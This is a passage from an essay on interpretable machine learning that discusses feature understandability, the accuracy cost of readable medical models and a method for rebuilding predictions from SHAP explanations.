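Researchers often measure a model's readability by its length. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) warns against this, even though it presents a method for making very short models. It cites Ivan Bratko's observation that short decision trees are often unnatural and unintuitive, even when they are more accurate than experts. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a tree's rules because they were too short. In another study it describes, people found larger models easier to understand on one dataset and smaller ones easier on another.

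A model can also be short but use features that mean nothing to its readers. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a questionnaire for measuring this, developed with 1,440 participants. Its eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones cover whether people know what a feature means and how it is measured, and whether they can see why it would help predict the outcome. A feature's score is its average rating from the people who will read the explanations. The score reflects how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they actually understand it.

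In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg and colleagues used these scores to choose features for predicting which customers would leave a phone company and which patients smoked. For each task, they picked the ten most informative features and then kept the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained models on the five most informative features regardless of how well people understood them. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new ratings and a slightly different first step. The table shows balanced accuracy.

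| Task and model | Most informative five | Understandable five |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Smokers, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Smokers, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |
| Phone customers, random forest, second study | 75.35% | 75.25% |
| Smokers, random forest, second study | 75.40% | 75.54% |

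Choosing familiar features lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in two of the six comparisons accuracy rose slightly. In the second study's smoking model, age and weight replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney measurement. The loss was small because several features carried similar information, which won't be true of every dataset.

On the smoking data, using fewer features reduced accuracy by almost eight points, whereas making the five-feature model more intuitive barely changed it. A random forest with all 24 features had a balanced accuracy of 83.1%, compared with about 75.5% for either set of five. The loss from sparsity may be even larger, because the researchers had tuned the five-feature models but not the full one. Sparsity and intuitiveness are therefore different properties. On the phone data, however, five features did no worse than all 19.

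These random forests use a few familiar features, but that does not make their calculations readable. They are still black boxes, and the explanations come from SHAP. The arrest rules discussed earlier, by contrast, are easy to follow but not intuitive.

Intuitiveness is also hard to judge without asking people. Hearing in the left ear was the hardest feature to understand in the first study's medical data, probably because people didn't recognise the measurement scale. That study had only about 14 ratings per feature, but hearing also scored comparatively low in the second study, which had about 30.

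In the second study, 60 people also compared pairs of explanations and chose the one they understood better. They picked the version with understandable features in 62% of choices on the phone data and 67% on the medical data. Another 59 people rated explanations separately on a scale from 10 to 50. The version with understandable features scored only 1.03 points higher on the phone data and 0.08 points higher on the medical data, and neither difference was significant. People evidently notice the difference between the versions when they see them side by side. Neither test measured whether people understood the prediction correctly.

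### Whether a less accurate model can lead to better care

The case for putting accuracy first is strongest in medicine. In 2019, the ethicist Alex John London argued that a less accurate model puts patients' health at risk, and that without evidence of some benefit to offset this, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". On this view, patients mainly want a treatment that works. London added that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't certain why lithium stabilises mood.

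Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that accuracy and patients' health can come apart. Their main argument has four steps:

1. A medical model usually gives advice, so its effect on a patient depends on what doctors do with that advice.
2. Doctors may use advice badly if they don't understand it. Experts often reject an algorithm's recommendations even when following them would give better results, and opacity makes this more likely.
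3. A more accurate black box can therefore lead to worse decisions than a less accurate model that doctors understand.
4. The purpose of medicine is to improve patients' health, so in such cases doctors should prefer the less accurate model.

They also argue that developers have a practical reason to accommodate doctors' preference for readable models, even if that preference is mere prejudice, because a model that doctors refuse to use helps nobody.

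The first step is true of most current uses, but not of a system that acts without a doctor. The second has mixed support. In Bogani and colleagues' experiments, showing people concepts did not increase their trust in the model, and those who had changed concepts were slightly less likely to say it could outperform a novice. Participants in Bell and colleagues' study found the interpretable models more confusing. If doctors reject good advice, training them or showing them evidence of the model's accuracy might also help, without making the model less accurate.

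The sparrow experiment allows a rough estimate of the trade-off. People who saw only the label were right in 85% of the cases the model got right and about 55% of those it got wrong. If they had followed a better model in the same way, they would have needed one that was right 93% of the time instead of 80% to match the 83% accuracy of people who could change concepts. On this estimate, a readable model could be 13 percentage points less accurate than a black box and still lead to equally good decisions. The same calculation for emails gives 6 points. These figures rest on differences of four and two percentage points that could be due to chance, and the experiments did not involve treating patients. They do show that a fairly small improvement in how people use a model can make up for a larger loss of accuracy.

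Hatherley and colleagues don't cite a trial in which a less accurate but more interpretable model improved patients' health, but they point out that such evidence was also lacking for the most accurate systems. London's comparison with aspirin supports black-box models less than it seems to, because drug trials measure what happens to patients and accuracy tests usually don't, as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models showed.

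The two sides are closer than they sound. London objects to preferring simple models without evidence that they help, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could greatly benefit medicine. They mainly disagree about who has to provide the evidence. London puts the burden on anyone who would give up accuracy, while Hatherley and colleagues think we can't presume that a more accurate model leads to better care. If the accuracy gap is large, London's position seems more reasonable, because the simpler model's extra wrong diagnoses are fairly certain and the improvement in doctors' decisions is speculative. If the gap is as small as in many of the tabular comparisons, how doctors use the model could easily matter more.

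### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Hatherley and colleagues doubt that a hospital can avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability just by adding explanations to a black box. For example, a black box might classify a patient as high risk and highlight the parts of a breast scan that most influenced the result. A doctor who disagrees would learn which parts of the scan mattered most, but would get little reason to change her mind.

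Selbæk and Hammer are more optimistic about explanations. Their method, described briefly at the start, replaces the person in an experiment like Hase and Bansal's with a fixed calculation. For SHAP, it works as follows:

1. Compute each feature's contribution to the black box's prediction for many training cases.
2. For each feature, sort these cases by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size and average the contributions in each group. The averages form a curve.
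3. For a new case, read the value off each curve and add the values to a constant.
4. Compare the total with the black box's output or with the real outcome.

The method fits no weights to the curves, so a good score has to come from the explanation. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, the R² for reproducing the black box's output from SHAP fell from 0.80 to −0.42, which is worse than always predicting the average. They also tested existing measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on few features. These measures ranked an intact explanation above a deliberately damaged one only about a third of the time, so sparse explanations aren't necessarily faithful.

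The next table shows how well each predictor ranked the real outcomes, averaged over eight classification datasets.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| GAM with smooth curves (splines), fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence plots | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer say these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use a readable model instead of explaining a black box. The GAM is less accurate than the black box on these datasets, and the SHAP curves contain nearly as much information about the outcome as the GAM does. A user could therefore keep the black box's accuracy and still see most of what the GAM would have shown.

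They anticipate the objection that an explanation might predict well without describing the black box faithfully. They answer first with their proof about partial dependence and independent features, then add that ordinary correlations reduce R² by only 1% to 2%. They estimated this loss by giving each curve an adjustable weight and measuring how much the fit improved. But the figure comes from artificial data with weak correlations. On their real datasets, the same adjustment raised R² from 0.70 to 0.81 for partial dependence but only from 0.80 to 0.82 for SHAP, so their answer is more convincing for SHAP.

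Even for SHAP, the curves leave out about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. SHAP's contributions for one patient add up to that patient's prediction, but blood pressure can contribute a different amount for another patient with the same reading, and the curve shows only the average. Someone who used the curves to work out how a change in blood pressure would affect the prediction could therefore be wrong, whereas a GAM's curves always show this correctly.

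The method also can't measure whether a person would understand the explanation. One of the datasets has 57 features, and a computer can add up 57 readings much more easily than a doctor can. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless in practice. In Bell and colleagues' study, SHAP charts did not reliably help people anticipate the black box's output. The property workers did best with the charts, but the school workers did best without them.

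Selbæk and Hammer say their results don't settle the dispute with Rudin, because the dispute is also about whether people can audit a model, challenge its decisions and find out how to get different ones. People can also correct a GAM directly, for example by flattening its asthma curve, which changes its predictions. Redrawing a SHAP plot doesn't change the black box, so someone has to retrain the model and check whether the pattern has gone.
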